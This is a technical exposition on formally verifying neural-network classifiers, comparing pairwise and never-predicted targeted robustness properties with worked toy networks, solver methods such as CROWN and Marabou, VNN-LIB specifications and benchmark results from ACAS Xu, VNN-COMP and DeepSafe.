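In this network, a condition on z1 is also a condition on the input, so the verifier can shorten the interval. For a neuron deeper inside a network, the condition z ≥ 0 can cut the ball along a complicated surface. β-CROWN, the part of the tool that handles such conditions, uses a multiplier β ≥ 0. When z ≥ 0, lead − β·z is never larger than the lead, so any lower bound on lead − β·z is also a lower bound on the lead. The verifier optimises β together with the slopes. The documentation for MathWorks' *verifyNetworkRobustness*, a MATLAB function that offers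 CROWN, α-CROWN and α,β-CROWN, describes β-CROWN as complete for networks whose only nonlinear parts are piecewise linear, such as ReLUs. It ranks α,β-CROWN as the tightest of the three, but also the slowest and most memory-intensive.

In their 2018 experiments on CROWN, Zhang and colleagues drew one random wrong label for each of 100 images and used binary search to find the largest radius that CROWN could certify against that label. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with 1,024 neurons per layer, the average L∞ radius was 0.00169, 26% larger than with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that used the same slope for the upper and lower lines. CROWN took about 17 seconds per image and Fast-Lin about 9.

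Without splitting, such radii can be much too small. Tjeng and colleagues computed exact distances for small digit classifiers and compared them with the lower bounds from Fast-Lin and several other incomplete methods. Under the L∞ norm, even the best bound was less than half the true distance. But part of this gap may come from the definitions. The exact distances are to inputs that the network classifies as the target, and these can lie further away than the nearest input where the target's score equals the original label's.

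### From one label to a full local check

Each method can reuse some work between the nine pairwise conditions of a local check with ten labels.

A constraint solver can check the nine conditions as alternatives in one query or as separate queries on different machines. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, tried using several machines on an ACAS Xu network, but for a different property, which limits how much each advisory's score may change within the ball. At one input, a proof took 38,161 seconds on one machine and 9,145 seconds on five. With a stricter limit, the same input had a counterexample, and the search took 7,548 seconds on one machine and 785 seconds on five. Five machines can be nearly ten times faster because the parallel run can stop once any machine finds a counterexample, while a single machine may first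 have to finish other alternatives, depending on the order in which it checks the labels.

A mixed-integer solver can minimise the original label's lead over each of the nine wrong labels separately, reusing the same neuron bounds. It can also compare the original label's score with the maximum of the wrong labels' scores in one program, as Tjeng and colleagues did. This single program needs an extra 0-or-1 variable for each wrong label that might attain the maximum, and they drop any label whose highest possible score is no higher than the lowest possible score of another wrong label.

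Bound propagation shares the most work between labels. In CROWN, the neurons' ranges depend only on the ball and the network, so the verifier can compute them once for all nine labels. For each label, it then only has to propagate one row of weights, w_y − w_t, back to the input. For a network with m layers of n neurons, Zhang and colleagues report that the whole calculation takes on the order of m²n³ operations. One extra row takes only about mn², because it passes through each layer's n-by-n weights once. Checking nine labels therefore takes little more computation than checking one, as long as the verifier doesn't have to split. If it does, the labels can share less of the work, because the neurons that matter for one lead may not matter for another.

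### A test against the second-best advisory

An experiment on ACAS Xu shows how much a verifier can gain from checking only one linear condition. In *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019) shrink the network before passing it to Marabou. Their method assumes that the network has a single output and that the property requires this output to stay below some value. For a pairwise property, the output can be the target's score minus the original label's, or the reverse in ACAS Xu, where the lowest-scoring label is chosen.

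The method first splits any neuron that pushes the network's single output both up and down into copies, so that raising a copy's value moves the output in only one direction. It then merges neurons of the same kind and chooses the new weights so that the output can only increase. For two neurons that push the output up through positive weights, the merged neuron takes the larger of each pair of incoming weights and the sum of the outgoing ones. If the small network's output stays below the limit, so does the original's. If Marabou finds a counterexample in the small network, the method tries it on the original. If the counterexample is spurious, the method undoes some of the merging and runs Marabou again.

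Elboher and colleagues sampled 20 inputs for each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which gave 900 queries. Each query had a 20-hour limit and tested whether the second-best advisory could match the selected one's score within an L∞ distance of 0.1 of the input.

| | Marabou alone | Marabou with abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| Queries solved, out of 900 | 893 | 805 |
| Median time on the 805 queries that both solved | 15.07 s | 0.026 s |

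The median fell by a factor of almost 600. On the queries it solved, the method needed an average of 104 neurons, compared with 310 in the original networks. However, the comparison of medians leaves out the 88 queries that plain Marabou solved and the version with abstraction did not. Abstraction was far faster on a typical query in this set, but plain Marabou was more likely to give an answer.

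The choice of inputs probably helped too. Elboher and colleagues picked inputs at which the selected advisory was far ahead of the second-best, so they expected the queries to be unsatisfiable. A large lead also leaves more room for a coarse approximation. On 90 other queries, which included properties specific to collision avoidance, the ranking by number solved was reversed, with 58 solved using abstraction and 35 without it. None of the 900 answers establishes local robustness, because each query left three of the five advisories unchecked.

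The times are now mainly of historical interest, since the best current tools settle every ACAS Xu query in VNN-COMP (a different set of queries) within about two minutes.

### Results for each label in current software

Engineers no longer have to write the pairwise conditions themselves to get a result for each label. MathWorks' function takes an input range and the correct label, and by default returns one result per image: "verified", "violated" or "unproven". A second output gives one of these results for each wrong label. (The documentation dates this feature to release R2025a in one place and R2026a in another.) Since R2026a, users can also have the function check only a single adversarial label that they name. The documentation describes these results in terms of the label that the network predicts, and a pairwise proof is enough to justify "verified" in that sense.

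The separate results matter most when the overall check fails. One example in the documentation runs CROWN on 500 images of handwritten digits. The code allows each pixel to change by up to 0.1, although the accompanying text gives 0.01. The function verifies 38 images and reports 462 as unproven. An image counts as unproven even if CROWN has excluded eight of the nine wrong digits. The function's second output shows which digits CROWN excluded, and the example plots the counts for every pair of true and adversarial digits. Another example on the same page uses α-CROWN and verifies 493 of 500 images, but it allows changes of only 0.01, so the two examples don't show how much α-CROWN improves on CROWN.

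The function gives results for each label, and lets the user name one label, only for networks in MATLAB's own format, but it runs α,β-CROWN only on networks from ONNX or PyTorch files. A user who gets "unproven" for one label therefore can't use the same function for a complete check of that label. The user can instead write a specification in the VNN-COMP format with f_t(x′) ≥ f_y(x′) as its only output condition, and run it directly in a complete verifier such as α,β-CROWN or Marabou.

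## Proving that the target never comes out on top

A counterexample to the never-predicted property must satisfy f_t(x′) ≥ f_i(x′) for every label i other than t, which is nine conditions if there are ten labels. To prove the property, a verifier has to show that at least one of the nine fails at every input in the ball. This means proving an "or" of nine inequalities, but bound propagation works with one linear function at a time.

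### One rival for the whole ball

For each label i other than t, let lead_i(x′) = f_i(x′) − f_t(x′), and call i a rival of t. Some rival beats t at x′ exactly when the largest lead there is positive. The never-predicted property therefore holds exactly when this number is positive:

v = min over x′ of (max over i of lead_i(x′))

A verifier that looks for one rival that stays ahead of t throughout the ball computes a different number:

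s = max over i of (min over x′ of lead_i(x′))

For any rival j and any input x′ in the ball, j's lowest lead over the ball is at most its lead at x′, which is at most the largest lead of any rival at x′. If x′ is the input where the largest lead is smallest, that largest lead is v, so j's lowest lead is at most v. This holds for every rival, so s ≤ v. A positive s therefore proves the property, but a negative s leaves it open because v could still be positive.

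s and v are equal exactly when one rival keeps a lead of at least v everywhere in the ball. They are always equal with two labels, because t has only one rival. They are also equal on any ball where local robustness holds, because the original label then has the largest lead at every input. The "or" can therefore create a gap between s and v only on balls where local robustness fails. Even there, a positive s is enough to prove that t never comes out on top.

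### Why a tighter relaxation may not help

The two-neuron network from earlier has such a gap at radius 1. Its hidden neurons are h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(−x), and its scores are a = 1.1 − 2·h1 − 0.9·h2, b = 1 − 0.9·h1 − 2·h2 and t = 0. Because t is always 0, the scores a and b are also the two leads. The lowest value of a is −0.9, at x = 1, and the lowest value of b is −1, at x = −1, so s = −0.9. The larger of a and b never falls below 0.1, so v = 0.1 and the network never predicts t.

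A verifier could try to prove this with a weighted average, w·a + (1 − w)·b, where w is between 0 and 1. The average is never higher than the larger score, so if the average stays positive, the property holds. It is also a single linear function of the hidden neurons, so bounding it costs about as much as bounding one lead. But at x = −1, where a is 0.2 and b is −1, the average is positive only if w is above 0.83. At x = 1, where a is −0.9 and b is 0.1, it is positive only if w is below 0.1. No fixed w satisfies both. (Weights that don't add up to 1 fail too, since rescaling them doesn't change the sign of the result.)

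The best choice is w = 0.5. It proves the property on some balls where neither rival is enough alone:

| Radius ε | Best single rival (s) | Best weighted average | True value (v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.035 | 0.37 |
| 1 | −0.9 | −0.4 | 0.1 |

The average works for ε below about 0.72, compared with 0.55 for the single rival.

All these values use exact ranges of the scores. A relaxation at radius 1 has the same problem. At x = 0, the upper lines of the standard ReLU relaxation allow h1 and h2 to be anything from 0 to 0.5, although both are really 0. If both are 0.5, then a = −0.35 and b = −0.45. This point is spurious, but it meets both conditions for a counterexample.

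The network produces the scores (0.2, −1) at x = −1 and (−0.9, 0.1) at x = 1, and the average of these two pairs is (−0.35, −0.45). Most relaxations that verifiers use are convex, which means they contain the average of any two of their points. Any convex relaxation that covers the whole ball must therefore include the spurious point (−0.35, −0.45), however tight it is.

The pairwise property doesn't have this problem because if y beats t at two outputs, y also beats t at their average. A tight enough convex relaxation can therefore always prove a true pairwise property without splitting, although computing that relaxation may be as hard as the original problem. For the never-predicted property, even a perfect convex relaxation can fail.

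### Splitting until one rival is enough

In the example, one split at x = 0 completes the proof. Both ReLUs are linear on each side of the split, and each side needs only one rival to beat t, which is b on the right and a on the left.

Even when every ReLU is linear, there may be no single rival that beats the target across the whole region. For example, a network with no hidden neurons could have rival scores a = 0.1 + x and b = 0.1 − x and target score t = 0, with x between −1 and 1. The larger rival score is always at least 0.1, so the target never comes out on top, but each rival's score falls to −0.9 at one end of the interval. A verifier that splits only neurons and checks one rival at a time can't complete the proof, because there are no neurons to split.

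The verifier can finish if it also splits the input interval, because if the property holds, a single rival scores higher than t throughout any small enough piece of the ball. It can instead use the weighted average, which for w = 0.5 equals 0.1 everywhere in this network. Some fixed weighting always works once every ReLU is decided, because the scores are then linear functions of the input, and linear programming duality guarantees a weighting whose minimum is exactly v for that case. A verifier that optimises the weights is therefore complete with neuron splits alone.

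Proving the never-predicted property can require more cases than proving the pairwise property, because the verifier may have to split a case even when its bounds are already exact.

### Imposing all the conditions together

Constraint solvers handle the nine conditions most naturally. In Marabou, as Wu and colleagues describe it, they are simply nine more linear constraints in the query, and the solver can use all of them in its deductions. For the two-neuron network at radius 1, a counterexample needs a ≤ 0 and b ≤ 0, which means

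2·h1 + 0.9·h2 ≥ 1.1

0.9·h1 + 2·h2 ≥ 1

Bound tightening then settles the query without a split:

1. Since h2 is at most 1, the first inequality requires 2·h1 ≥ 0.2, so h1 is at least 0.1.
2. The first ReLU is therefore active, so x = h1 and x is at least 0.1.
3. The input of the other neuron is −x, which is negative, so h2 = 0.
4. The second inequality now requires 0.9·h1 ≥ 1, so h1 would have to be at least 1.11. As h1 is at most 1, the query is unsatisfiable.

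The pairwise query contains only the first inequality and has real counterexamples, such as x = 0.6. In this example, adding the extra condition makes the query unsatisfiable and also provides the last step of the proof.

A mixed-integer program can compute v directly. It minimises a new variable that must be at least as large as every lead, so at the optimum this variable equals the largest lead. This takes one linear inequality per rival and none of the extra 0-or-1 variables that a single program for full local robustness needs. In the example, the first linear program gives −0.4, the same as the best weighted average. Branching on either neuron then gives two cases, both with positive minima.

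Bound propagation can use the conditions jointly by discarding inputs that it has already proved safe. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, developed such a method, which is now part of α,β-CROWN. On the example, CROWN's lower bounds on the two scores are

a ≥ −0.35 − 0.55x

b ≥ −0.45 + 0.55x

A counterexample needs both a ≤ 0 and b ≤ 0. The first bound rules out a ≤ 0 when x is below −0.64, and the second rules out b ≤ 0 when x is above 0.82, so the verifier can drop inputs outside [−0.64, 0.82]. The straight lines around the ReLUs fit more closely over this shorter interval, and recomputing the two bounds leaves only inputs between about 0.085 and 0.103. Both neurons are decided there, and b is at least 0.9, which rules out a counterexample and completes the proof without a split. The convexity obstacle no longer applies because the verifier doesn't have to cover x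 = −1 and x = 1 with the same relaxation.

With thousands of inputs, each condition cuts the box at an angle. Zhou and colleagues offer two ways to use the cut. One, relaxed clipping, shrinks the box to the smallest one that contains every point the condition allows. A formula gives the new limits in a number of steps proportional to the number of inputs. The verifier then re-evaluates its stored linear bounds for the hidden neurons over the smaller box. On a network with three hidden layers and 800 to 1,600 undecided neurons, this takes 0.3 seconds per case, compared with 10 seconds for propagating all the bounds again.

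"Complete clipping" keeps the slanted cut. It gives each condition a non-negative multiplier, as β-CROWN does for the conditions from splits, and optimises one multiplier at a time to tighten the bound on a neuron. Stopping early can loosen the bound, but the bound still holds. A round took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor, while Gurobi, limited to ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds and was about equally accurate.

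Zhou and colleagues report up to 96% fewer cases during branch and bound. That is their best result across a broad range of benchmarks, and their method also uses the conditions that come from splitting neurons. So the figure doesn't measure how much a verifier gains from using nine output conditions instead of one.

Other tools use output constraints in a similar way. The documentation for auto_LiRPA, the bound-propagation library behind α,β-CROWN, lists a method called INVPROP that uses them to tighten bounds. In the 2025 competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, the developers of CORA, a MATLAB tool from the Technical University of Munich, say that it repeatedly encloses the set of unsafe inputs and uses the enclosure to refine the input region.

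### Computing the maximum inside the network

Some verification methods accept a condition on only one output. A user can still check the never-predicted property with them by adding neurons that compute the highest rival score. For two scores p and q,

max(p, q) = q + ReLU(p − q)

The larger of two scores p and q is q + ReLU(p − q), since the ReLU adds the difference if p is larger and nothing otherwise. With K labels, there are K − 1 labels other than the target t, so finding the highest of their scores takes K − 2 such steps, or 8 extra ReLUs for ten labels and 98 for a hundred. A final linear neuron subtracts the score of t from that highest score, and the property holds if the result is always positive. This has the same form as a pairwise property, so any method from the previous section applies.

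The added ReLUs don't avoid the difficulty, though. In the two-neuron network, the highest rival score is b + ReLU(a − b). The difference a − b ranges from −1 to 1.2 over the ball, so the new neuron is undecided. Bounding it from below by a line of slope w gives

b + ReLU(a − b) ≥ b + w·(a − b) = w·a + (1 − w)·b

This is the weighted average again, with the slope as the weight. α-CROWN would find w = 0.5 and the bound −0.4.

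Splitting on the added neuron doesn't improve this bound by itself. It creates one case where a ≥ b and another where b ≥ a, but the relaxation of the two original neurons contains a point where a and b are both −0.4, which belongs to both cases. The split helps only if the verifier also uses the new condition to narrow the ranges of the original neurons. A split on h1 or h2 proves the property at once, so a verifier that starts with the added neuron may waste a split.

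Afzal, Akshay and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, extend the idea to any combination of linear output conditions with "and" and "or". They translate the combination into a few extra layers, so that the verifier only has to check the sign of one output. Their building block is a sum of ReLUs, which is zero if none of its inputs is positive and positive if at least one is. For the never-predicted property, the sum is

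ReLU(lead_1) + ReLU(lead_2) + ...

with one term for each of the K − 1 rivals. It is positive exactly when some rival beats t. This takes one more ReLU than the chain of maxima, but all of them fit in a single layer. The sum is exactly 0 at every counterexample, however far ahead t is, whereas the highest lead also shows by how much the property fails.

The main advantage is that users don't have to modify the verifier. Afzal and colleagues ran 8,870 benchmark queries on networks with up to 138 million parameters, and report that their layers clearly outperformed earlier special-purpose encodings. Those encodings were for properties such as a limit on how far the network's confidence may fall, so the result is little evidence about the never-predicted property.

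Their treatment of confidence does lead to a useful weaker version of it. Suppose a user can accept that the network sometimes predicts t, but not that it does so with a softmax probability of b percent or more. It is enough to prove that at every input some rival i satisfies

f_t(x′) < f_i(x′) + δ, where δ = −ln(100/b − 1)

For b = 50, δ is 0 and the condition is the never-predicted property itself. For b = 80, δ is about 1.39, so t may have the highest score as long as some rival is less than 1.39 behind. The condition is still an "or", with a constant added to each rival's score, and all the remedies above still apply. If the condition fails, t's probability at the violating input may still be below 80%, and with ten labels it could be as low as 31%.

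### Falling back on the pairwise property

A user can also avoid the "or" by trying to prove the pairwise property first, since it implies that the target is never predicted. In the two-neuron network, this works up to about half the radius at which the never-predicted property fails.

If the verifier instead returns an input with a third label on top, that label is a good candidate to try next, either as a rival for the whole ball or in a weighted average with y. Bound propagation can also test every rival on the whole ball with little computation. The verifier needs to split or impose the conditions jointly only if all of these bounds are negative.

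### "And" and "or" in specification files

Because files in VNN-LIB, the format that VNN-COMP uses for specifications, define the counterexample, "and" and "or" trade places in them. For a network with three labels, where Y0 is the score of the original label and Y1 that of the target, the output conditions are:

| Property to prove | Condition on the counterexample |
|---|---|
| Local robustness | Y1 ≥ Y0 or Y2 ≥ Y0 |
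| Pairwise property for label 1 | Y1 ≥ Y0 |
| Never-predicted property for label 1 | Y1 ≥ Y0 and Y1 ≥ Y2 |

The last row needs "and", though it is easy to write "or" by analogy with the first row. With "or", the solver would look for an input at which the target outscores at least one other label. The unperturbed input meets that condition unless the target scores lowest there, so the answer would almost always be "satisfiable", whether or not the network ever predicts the target.

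According to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), the first version of the format had no formal syntax, and developers of different solvers implemented incompatible variants. It also had no formal semantics, so nothing defined exactly which mathematical problem a file described. The second version defines what each query means and has a grammar that lets users nest "and" and "or" freely. It also requires a number type, such as 32-bit floating point, for every input and output. The type matters for ties, because two scores that differ as real numbers can become equal after rounding.

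*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new version in December 2025. It defines subsets of the language that a verifier may support, and a standard command that lets users check what a verifier supports. The command is useful because a verifier can accept a format without handling it well. Afzal and colleagues observe that most leading verifiers work best with output conditions joined only by "and" or only by "or". Mixed conditions can be slow to verify, and gradient attacks can't always handle them.

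The never-predicted query for one label uses only "and", so it belongs to the simpler kind. Excluding two target labels at once requires joining two "and" lists with "or", because a counterexample can put either target on top. VNN-COMP allows this form, but a user can also run one query for each target and accept the result only if both are unsatisfiable. *Verifying a specification*, a page in the documentation for Vehicle, explains that queries often don't support "or" at all, so one property can require many queries. Vehicle generates these queries automatically from a higher-level specification.

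For such verifiers, the never-predicted property is simpler to state than local robustness because it takes one query with nine conditions instead of nine queries with one condition each.

### A targeted benchmark from 2021

VNN-COMP 2021 included Marabou-cifar10, a set of targeted queries that the Marabou team proposed. It used three convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, with 2,568, 4,944 and 10,528 ReLUs and test accuracies of 63%, 70% and 74%. The team chose correctly classified images at random and used the next class in the list, (correct label + 1) mod 10, as the target. The L∞ radius was 0.012 or 0.024, about 3 or 6 steps on the 0 to 255 colour scale. Each query had a five-minute time limit.

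Bak and colleagues report these results for the five tools that settled the most queries:

| Tool | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 52 |
| OVAL | 0 | 53 |
| ERAN | 0 | 52 |
| VeriNet | 0 | 52 |
| Marabou | 0 | 29 |

Bak and colleagues don't state the total number of queries. The competition allowed six hours per benchmark, so with five minutes per query there were at most 72. α,β-CROWN and OVAL each settled 53, so each left at most 19 open. Marabou left up to 43 open. If the one proof and OVAL's 53 refutations are all correct, they concern different queries, so the tools together left at most 18 open.

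As stated in words, the property was that the network does not misclassify the image as the target label, meaning that it never predicts the target. But if the specification files compare the target only with the correct label, some of the refutations may not show the network predicting the target.

The set yielded one proof and more than fifty refutations, so it shows almost nothing about how hard it is to prove that a label is never predicted. The tools proved full local robustness for many images in another CIFAR-10 set from the same competition. α,β-CROWN proved it for 58 of 72 images, and no tool refuted any. But the designers of that set had trained the networks against attacks, used radii of only 1/255 and 2/255, and kept only images on which a gradient attack had failed. Those choices explain why the tools proved the stronger property more often there than they proved the weaker one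 on the Marabou networks.

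## Why the search for one label's counterexample can run long

Suppose the perturbation ball around a photograph of a dog contains an image that the network labels "cat". A check for local robustness can stop as soon as the verifier finds that image. If the user only wants to rule out "car", the verifier has to continue until it finds an image that the network labels "car" or proves that the ball contains none. Ruling out "car" alone is a weaker guarantee than local robustness, but it can take much longer to check.

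### What the ball contains

How the two checks compare depends on which labels the network predicts in the ball.

In a locally robust ball, the local check has to exclude every wrong label, including the target t. With ten labels, the pairwise query for t is one of nine, so a verifier that goes through the labels one at a time can't finish the local check before it finishes that query. Likewise, in branch and bound, any set of cases that is enough to prove that the original label y outscores every wrong label is also enough to prove that y outscores t. In practice, the query for t may still take longer than the local check, because verifiers choose their splits by rules of thumb and may choose worse ones for t alone. Checking only t can also save little time if t is much harder to exclude than the other labels, because the query for t then takes up most of the local check.

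If the network predicts t somewhere in the ball, both searches end with a counterexample. Any input where t scores at least as high as y also violates local robustness, but many violations involve other labels, so fewer inputs, often far fewer, would end the targeted search.

If the network isn't locally robust but never predicts the wrong label t in the ball, the local robustness search ends at the first misclassified input it finds. The targeted search has no counterexample to find, so the verifier has to rule out t throughout the ball, including the regions where another label scores higher than the correct label y.

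| Labels in the ball | Local check | Check for t alone | What a proof for t adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only y | proof for every wrong label | proof for one label | nothing, once the local proof is complete |
| Others, including t | ends at any wrong label | ends only at t | no proof exists |
| Others, but not t | ends at any wrong label | proof over the whole ball | excludes t although local robustness fails |

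The last row pairs a local check that can end early with a targeted check that can't. It is also the only row in which a targeted proof gives the user something that a completed local check doesn't. Where y is the only label, the local proof already covers t, and where the network predicts t, there is no guarantee to be had. (If the local check runs out of time, a proof for t alone can be useful in a locally robust ball too, because it may be the only result the user gets.)

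Which row applies can depend on the definition of "targeted". In the two-neuron network from earlier, with labels a, b and t and original label a, the pairwise property for t fails from radius 0.55, but the never-predicted property fails only from 10/9. At radius 0.8, a pairwise query can therefore stop once it finds the counterexample x = 0.6, where t outscores a. A never-predicted query on the same ball still needs a complete proof, which is harder because, as the previous section explained, no single rival beats t everywhere.

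### Proofs on balls that are already too large

A targeted proof can add information to a completed local check only if the ball is larger than the local radius, the smallest distance at which any wrong label scores as high as y. More neurons are undecided on balls of that size than on smaller ones.

The effect is easy to calculate for a neuron in the first layer. If the neuron's input is z at the centre of an L∞ ball of radius ε, its input over the ball ranges from z − ε·w to z + ε·w, where w is the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Take a neuron with z = 3 and w = 100. At ε = 2/255, its input lies between about 2.2 and 3.8, so the neuron is always active and the verifier can replace it exactly with a linear formula. At ε = 8/255, its input lies between about −0.1 and 6.1, so the verifier has to relax the neuron or split on it. Neurons in later layers usually become undecided too,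 because their inputs depend on neurons whose ranges have widened.

Proof time can rise steeply with the radius. In the ACAS Xu runs described earlier, a tenfold larger radius lengthened one proof from seconds to hours. Once the ball grows past the local radius, the local check only has to find a counterexample, which usually gets easier as the ball grows and contains more of them. The check for t still needs a proof until the ball reaches the target's own radius.

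Just below the pairwise radius for t, the targeted proof also has the least room for error. At ε = 0.54, for example, the two-neuron network's smallest lead of a over t is only 0.02, so a verifier whose bound on that lead is off by more than 0.02 has to split. A handful of random inputs would refute local robustness at the same ε, because the network predicts b on 42% of the ball.

Verifiers tend to refute properties faster than they prove them. Gopinath and colleagues observed in 2017 that Reluplex typically solved satisfiable queries faster than unsatisfiable ones. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) similarly observe that, for current tools, gradient attacks often expose a failure of robustness quickly, and the hard instances are those where the property holds but is difficult to prove. A targeted query belongs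 to that hard group when the ball contains wrong labels but not the chosen one, even though the local query on the same ball is among the easy ones.

### How rare the target can be

When the network does predict t somewhere, the search may still be long because those inputs are rare. At radius 1.2, the ball of the two-neuron network is the interval from −1.2 to 1.2, which has length 2.4. Every violation lies on its right-hand side:

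| Condition | Inputs that meet it | Share of the ball | Average number of random draws needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some wrong label scores at least as high as a | x ≥ 1/11 | 46% | 2.2 |
| t scores at least as high as a | x ≥ 0.55 | 27% | 3.7 |
| t has the highest score | x ≥ 10/9 | 3.7% (1/27) | 27 |

The share of the ball where the network predicts t shrinks quickly as the radius falls toward 10/9, and below that radius the network never predicts t. At ε = 1.12, local counterexamples still fill 46% of the ball, but the network predicts t on only 1 input in 252, so a run of 100 random draws would miss t about two times in three. At ε = 1.1, every run would miss because the ball contains no input that the network labels t. The user could not tell from the failed draws which of the two radii they came from.

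The gap between random sampling and gradient-based search can be much larger for networks with more inputs. Suppose a network predicts t only when 20 particular pixels are all brighter than in the original image. If each pixel is independently as likely to be brighter as darker, a random image in the ball has a 1 in 2^20 chance, or about one in a million, of meeting that condition. An attacker who follows the gradient may need only a few steps, because the gradient gives the direction in which to change each of those pixels to raise the score of t.

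Complete solvers don't draw inputs at random either, so these shares are a poor guide to their running times. At radius 1.2, a constraint solver looking for an input where t scores highest can repeat the previous section's deductions to find that the hidden neuron h1 is active, h2 is zero, and x must therefore be at least 10/9. Bound tightening thus finds the target's whole interval without splitting. For the alternative "b scores at least as high as a", the solver gets 1.1·h1 − 1.1·h2 ≥ 0.1, which requires h1 ≥ 1/11 and leads just as quickly to the local counterexamples. The solver does about the same amount of work in both cases, although the set of local counterexamples is more than twelve times as large as the target's.

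In a larger network, the solver's work depends on how many cases it has to close before it reaches one that contains a counterexample. If the network predicts only y and some other wrong label in a case, the local search can end there, but the targeted search has to prove that t is excluded and move on to the next case. If t appears in only one of a thousand cases, a solver with a good rule for choosing cases may open that one first, while a solver with a bad rule may close the other 999 beforehand. The share of the ball's volume where the network predicts t need not match the share of cases that contain t, and even a tiny region can lie in the first case the solver opens.

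### Attacks that stop at another label

Most verifiers run a gradient attack before attempting a proof. The simplest quantity for a targeted attack to increase is the score of t minus the score of y. This is the right quantity for refuting the pairwise property, but an attack that uses it to search for an input the network classifies as t can end at one the network classifies as something else.

A small linear classifier shows how. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, which both start at 0 and can each change by up to 1. Its three scores are

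y = 1

t = 0.2 + x1 + 0.5·x2

c = 0.1 + 2·x2

Both inputs raise t, and neither affects y. A PGD attack on an L∞ ball usually moves every input by the same amount in the direction that helps, so it increases x1 and x2 together:

| x1 | x2 | y | t | c | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | y |
| 0.54 | 0.54 | 1 | 1.01 | 1.18 | c |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.7 | 2.1 | c |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.9 | t |

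If the attack stops as soon as t exceeds y, it stops near x1 = x2 = 0.54, where the network predicts c. If it continues until t − y is as large as possible, it ends at the corner, where the network still predicts c. Yet the ball does contain inputs that the network labels t, such as the one in the last row. The attack misses them because increasing x2 raises c even more than it raises t, and the attack only tries to increase t − y, which does not include c.

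An attack can avoid this by raising the score of t minus the highest other score. This attack also starts by increasing both inputs, but at x2 = 0.45 the score of c reaches that of y. Any further increase in x2 raises the score of c more than that of t, so the attack holds x2 near 0.45 and increases only x1. The network predicts t once x1 passes about 0.58.

Even with the right quantity, the attack can get stuck. In the two-neuron network at radius 1.2, the score of a falls in both directions from 0, so moving left also brings t closer to a. An attack that starts left of 0 therefore moves to the left end of the interval and gets stuck there, with a at 0.02 and t at 0. Only the half of the starting points to the right of 0 lead to t. An untargeted attack that raises the highest wrong score against a works from 71% of starting points. Between −0.5 and 0 the highest wrong score is b's, and b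 gains on a as x increases, so the attack moves right and succeeds. The gap between 71% and 50% is much smaller than the gap between 46% and 3.7% for random draws, and several random restarts would nearly always find either kind of counterexample.

A targeted attack can therefore fail for at least three reasons. The ball may contain no input that the network labels t, the attack may have started in the wrong place, or the quantity it optimized may have led it to another label. The user can check for the third by running the network on the attack's final input. If the network gives that input a label other than y or t, local robustness has failed, and it makes sense to repeat the attack with the scores of all the other labels included in that quantity.

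### The DeepSafe experiments

The 2017 *DeepSafe* experiments show how often each of these outcomes occurred in an early test. Gopinath and colleagues looked for regions in which a network ought to give only one label, rather than placing balls around individual inputs. They built these regions from labelled data with k-means clustering, which groups points around k centres. They set k to the number of labels, then clustered again inside every group that contained more than one label, until none did. For each cluster, they took a ball around its centre whose radius was the average distance from the centre to the cluster's members. Using the average instead of the largest distance excluded the sparse edges, where a change of label might be legitimate.

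Gopinath and colleagues ran their first test on one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which chooses between five advisories. They grouped 2,662,704 inputs of five numbers each into 7,100 clusters with more than one input and 146 with a single input. They then ran Reluplex on the 40 densest clusters, with a separate pairwise query for each of the four wrong advisories and a limit of 12 hours per cluster.

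| Result | Clusters |
|---|---|
| All four wrong advisories excluded | 18 |
| Some excluded, timeouts on the others | 9 |
| Timeouts only | 3 |
| At least one counterexample | 6 |

The numbers add up to 36, and Gopinath and colleagues don't account for the other four clusters.

In nine clusters, the separate queries gave proofs for some advisories although the full check never finished. A single query joining all the alternatives by "or" would have returned only a timeout. The solver found no counterexample in these clusters, so they may be completely safe, and they don't show that a targeted guarantee can hold where local robustness fails. It is also unclear how hard the unfinished queries were. Gopinath and colleagues checked the labels one after another, and if the queries for a cluster shared its 12 hours, the last ones may have had little time.

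For the six clusters with counterexamples, the developers of the ACAS Xu networks advised that a counterexample was more likely to be a real fault if the intruder's heading and both aircraft's speeds matched those of nearby inputs that the network handled correctly. Gopinath and colleagues therefore fixed these three inputs and let only the distance and angle to the intruder vary. They did this twice for each cluster, once with the values at its centre and once with the combination that occurred most often in it. In two clusters, Reluplex proved that no such counterexample existed. In the other four it found some, including inputs for which the network advised a strong left turn instead of a strong right one. The domain experts accepted these as valid but considered them border cases of little importance.

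The proofs cover only about 5% of the volume of each ACAS Xu cluster's spherical region. Gopinath and colleagues formed the clusters with Euclidean (L2) distance, but Reluplex can't express that distance, so they checked an L1 ball with the same radius. The L1 ball lies inside the L2 ball because the L1 distance between two points is never smaller than the L2 distance. (The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round but draws the right conclusion from it.) Any counterexample in the L1 ball is therefore also in the L2 ball, but a proof for the L1 ball doesn't cover the rest of the L2 ball. With five inputs, an L1 ball of radius r has volume 32/120·r⁵ and an L2 ball has volume 8π²/15·r⁵, a ratio of about 5%.

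The second test used a classifier for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. This time Gopinath and colleagues also formed the clusters with L1 distance, so the checked region and the cluster's ball were the same. The 60,000 training images gave 4,524 clusters with more than one image and 3,029 with a single image. Reluplex again had 12 hours for each of the ten densest clusters. It found a counterexample for every target in all ten, except for the lowest-scoring digit in each of the two densest. For those two, Gopinath and colleagues don't say whether Reluplex proved that the digit was excluded or ran out of time.

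So almost all the MNIST clusters fall into the group where the target's score reaches the correct label's score. This is not surprising, because each ball's radius is the average distance from different people's versions of a digit to their common centre, which leaves room for large changes. Gopinath and colleagues also expected this kind of network to be easy to fool.

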